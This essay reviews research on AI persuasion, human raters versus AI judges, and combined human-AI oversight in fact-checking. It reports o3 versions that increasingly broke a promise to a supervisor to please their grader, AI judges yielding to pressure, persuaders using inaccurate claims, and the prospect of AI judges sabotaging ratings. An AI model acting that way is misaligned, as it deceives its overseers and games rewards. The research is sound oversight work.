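Current AI models can be more persuasive than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and researched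 them in advance. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length.

This study tested persuasion, not rating. The researchers told the models to persuade, and no ground truth shows whether a change of opinion about a policy is a mistake. Unlike Wen and colleagues' raters, the participants were not asked to find errors.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report a result that is still relevant to raters, which is that people could barely tell accurate claims in the conversations from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. A rater who judges an argument by how well informed it sounds could make the same error, and the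 invented statistics in the open-access example worked this way.

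## Comparing human raters, AI judges and the two combined

Because raters make mistakes, some researchers would replace them with AI judges, while others would keep human raters and give them help from AI.

AI judges can be more accurate than human raters and cost far less. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI judges with a fact-checking tool agreed with the ground truth on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests time limits and fatigue as possible reasons, and cites Hosking and colleagues' finding that an assertive tone distorts how many factual errors people report. On one task in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), annotating 1,000 outputs cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with an AI model.

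Charlie, a commenter on LessWrong, argues that people are too inconsistent for better working conditions to solve the problem. Charlie also argues that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently good AI could predict its verdict. If the prediction is accurate, Charlie writes, "actual humans meeting in committee is unnecessary".

Charlie was replying to *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post in which Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain and two colleagues argue for combining people and AI. Their goal, which they call amplified oversight, is to use AI to help people supervise AI whose work they could not check well alone. Their strongest argument is that if people and AI make different mistakes, a combination can be more accurate than either, even if people are not better raters than AI. This is called human–AI complementarity.

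### Sending the hard cases to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this argument on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind paper behind the post. They asked people and an AI judge to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users.

The AI judge searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

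Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6% and the AI judge 87.7%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, still below the AI judge.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI judge's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI judge 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore used people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI judge's for the other 1,638.

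The table shows the effect, calculated from the published percentages. In the last row, raters could also see the AI judge's search results and the quotations it had selected, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences.

| Who judged the 280 hard sentences | Correct on the other 1,638 | Correct on the 280 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 1,513 | 169 | 1,682 (87.7%) |
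| People | 1,513 | 200 | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| People shown evidence | 1,513 | 237 | 1,750 (91.2%) |

Jain and colleagues report 91.3% for the last row, and the small difference comes from rounding. People's 10.8-point lead on the hard sentences adds only 1.6 points overall, because those sentences make up 15% of the set.

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI judge alone, so the gain is unlikely to be entirely luck.

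### Why evidence helped more than a verdict

Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of showing the AI judge's work to raters. They tested each on a separate group of about 70 people, and another group worked without the AI judge. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 hard sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI judge was right | When the AI judge was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
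| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures, given that the AI judge was right on 60.5% of these sentences.)

Raters who saw the AI judge's reasoning and verdict did best when the judge was right and much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The drop in accuracy when the judge was wrong is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong verdict where the rater would have done better alone. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was not significantly better than with no help.

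A likely explanation is that raters can agree with a finished argument without checking it, but have to reach their own conclusion from quotations. Quotations can also help when the AI judge's verdict is wrong, because the judge may have found good evidence and reasoned badly from it. Jain and colleagues favour this explanation but did not test it directly.

Raters over-relied on the AI judge even though the screen warned them it could be wrong. In a further experiment, a bonus for accuracy worth as much as the hourly wage did not reduce the problem. Showing raters two AI arguments, one for each verdict, prevented over-reliance, but these raters scored 64.9%, no better than people working alone. They had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version and may have ignored it.

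Evidence alone was the only one of the nine forms of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). This result is less convincing than it would be from a single planned test, because it was one of nine comparisons.

### How practice changed the result

In a later round, when raters had done more fact-checking, evidence no longer helped them significantly. Individuals working without assistance scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the hard sentences. Showing raters the AI judge's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%.

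Experienced raters had probably become better at finding and weighing evidence themselves, so the AI judge's quotations added little, but a wrong verdict from the judge could still mislead them.

Practice may also explain much of the 91.3% result. That experiment was open to people who had taken part before, and raters individually scored 75.1% on the hard sentences with evidence, only one point above the 74.1% that practised raters later scored without evidence. In the later round, combining people with the AI judge gave 90.3% when people had no help and 90.5% when they had evidence. The study is therefore good evidence for sending hard cases to people, but weaker evidence that AI help makes those people more accurate.

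### Correct labels from careful people

The ground truth in this study also came from people. Three raters with special training in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct. Other skilled raters wrote the examples that the AI judge learned its method from.

The AI judge was therefore better than ordinary raters at matching the verdicts of careful ones. The ordinary raters worked through about 25 sentences an hour in the first round. The study could not have shown that the AI judge was better than the careful raters, because it counted any disagreement with them as the AI judge's mistake.

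No one had trained a model to get false sentences past these raters or this AI judge. In Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, training against a flawed reward made wrong answers more convincing. Training a model against the combined system would reward it for errors that the AI judge confidently accepts. Under this system, the AI judge would have decided 1,638 sentences without human review, and it was wrong on about 125 of them.

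### When people research questions beyond their expertise

Earlier evidence for combining people and AI looked stronger. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported in 2022 that people who chatted with an unreliable model substantially outperformed both the model alone and themselves without it.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts from that study. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they didn't talk to the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy would be more accurate than either people or the model alone as long as people know things that the model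 doesn't, but the advantage would fade as models learn more.

This explanation is plausible, but the transcripts do not prove it, because hard questions might cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent on QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. People had no time to read the stories in full, so they could rarely have known the answer in advance.

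Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to answer correctly alone. In the first, 192 people could consult GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. People who chatted with it scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had accepted all its answers. Those who also saw its arguments for both options scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

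The main experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

People scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Each person had done about 16 hours of research, but on average the group would have done no worse by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

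Even when GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after trying to check it, which often made mistakes harder to correct. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the answer. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong would have helped a non-expert find the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. It fits the fact-checking results, where raters did best when they saw evidence without a verdict. But the questions in the two studies were very different. A search can often settle whether strawberries contain much vitamin C, but someone without legal training may not recognise a passage that contradicts an AI's answer about hearsay. Recchia and colleagues say their results may not apply to expert raters or to more elaborate methods,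 such as debates over several turns.

### Testing AI judges by the same standard

AI judges have weaknesses too. Some come from people, as when reward models favour sycophantic answers.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people and AI judges notice when someone misreports their choices. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained why. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They did not object in 91% of these cases. One person praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

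This suggests that a rater's explanation is poor evidence of why they chose an answer. It doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, since developers don't normally swap raters' choices and the original choices may have been sound.

Wu then told 15 AI judges, without pressing them to agree, that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the AI judges still had their original response in the conversation, while people could no longer see the two answers side by side.

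The AI judges' performance depended partly on that record. When Wu had them state a choice without giving reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false report. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still caught nearly every swap.

Open pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu reported the AI judges' choices correctly but pressed the judges to change them, the typical judge did so 91.4% of the time. Developers can avoid this problem by not letting anyone argue with the judge.

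Kenton and colleagues found that an AI judge can get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as a model is trained against it, a problem that testing the judge alone cannot reveal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how such training affects the model. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. None of these versions had been through safety training.

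The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that its automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool, and required it to promise a supervisor that it would not use that tool.

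| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version gave much more weight to the grader's supposed preferences. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Its response to conflicts between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

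The results come from a single training run, and implanting beliefs this way may have had side effects. The grader in the documents was an automated system for scoring code, and the experiment did not compare it with human raters, so the results do not favor people over AI judges. They do suggest that a model would have the same incentive to please its grader if the rater were replaced.

### How long will people have something to add?

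Jain and colleagues argue that a team of people and AI should be harder to exploit than either alone, because a trick that fools one may not fool the other. This works only if both check the same answer, but their method gave each sentence to either a person or an AI.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having an AI judge rate everything and people also rate a sample. People would rate more of the kinds of item for which the AI judge predicts human ratings poorly. If the sample included answers the AI judge was confident about, people might catch some of the errors that Jain and colleagues' method would hide from them. But Kim's method uses human ratings as the standard, so it cannot correct mistakes that people share.

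Jain and colleagues also worry that advanced AI judges might deliberately sabotage the rating. People can be dishonest too, but institutions have much more experience guarding against that.

People have a different kind of authority on questions of value. Bridgers, replying to Charlie on behalf of the post's authors, argues that an action cannot be in line with human values if no one would endorse it even under the best conditions. Charlie agrees that people are the source of human values, but thinks an AI could learn to predict their judgements. Bridgers answers that people would still have to check the predictions, and keep checking as values change. This is a good reason to consult people regularly, but not to have them rate every answer. Bridgers accepts that people's role could shrink if an AI proved accurate at predicting their judgements.

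On questions with a correct answer, people may already add little to an AI's judgement. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues repeated the approach in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the majority vote of ordinary people scored 49.9%. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone, which is too few to rule out chance.

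People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so using the human answer on exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, and on the deception questions it predicted the AI's errors no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which was not significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, although people did no worse than they had without help.

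The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini is far from the strongest current model. Experts might add more on the specialist questions, while a stronger AI would probably make fewer mistakes for people to correct.

In 2026, researchers who had worked on the combined approach at Google DeepMind left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that will develop it further. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, is backing it with $11 million, including $7 million for the first year. The founders plan to spend the first six months building better judges out of people, AI or both. They broadly share the common expectation that people's role will shrink, but think that for many years people will have strengths that AI lacks.
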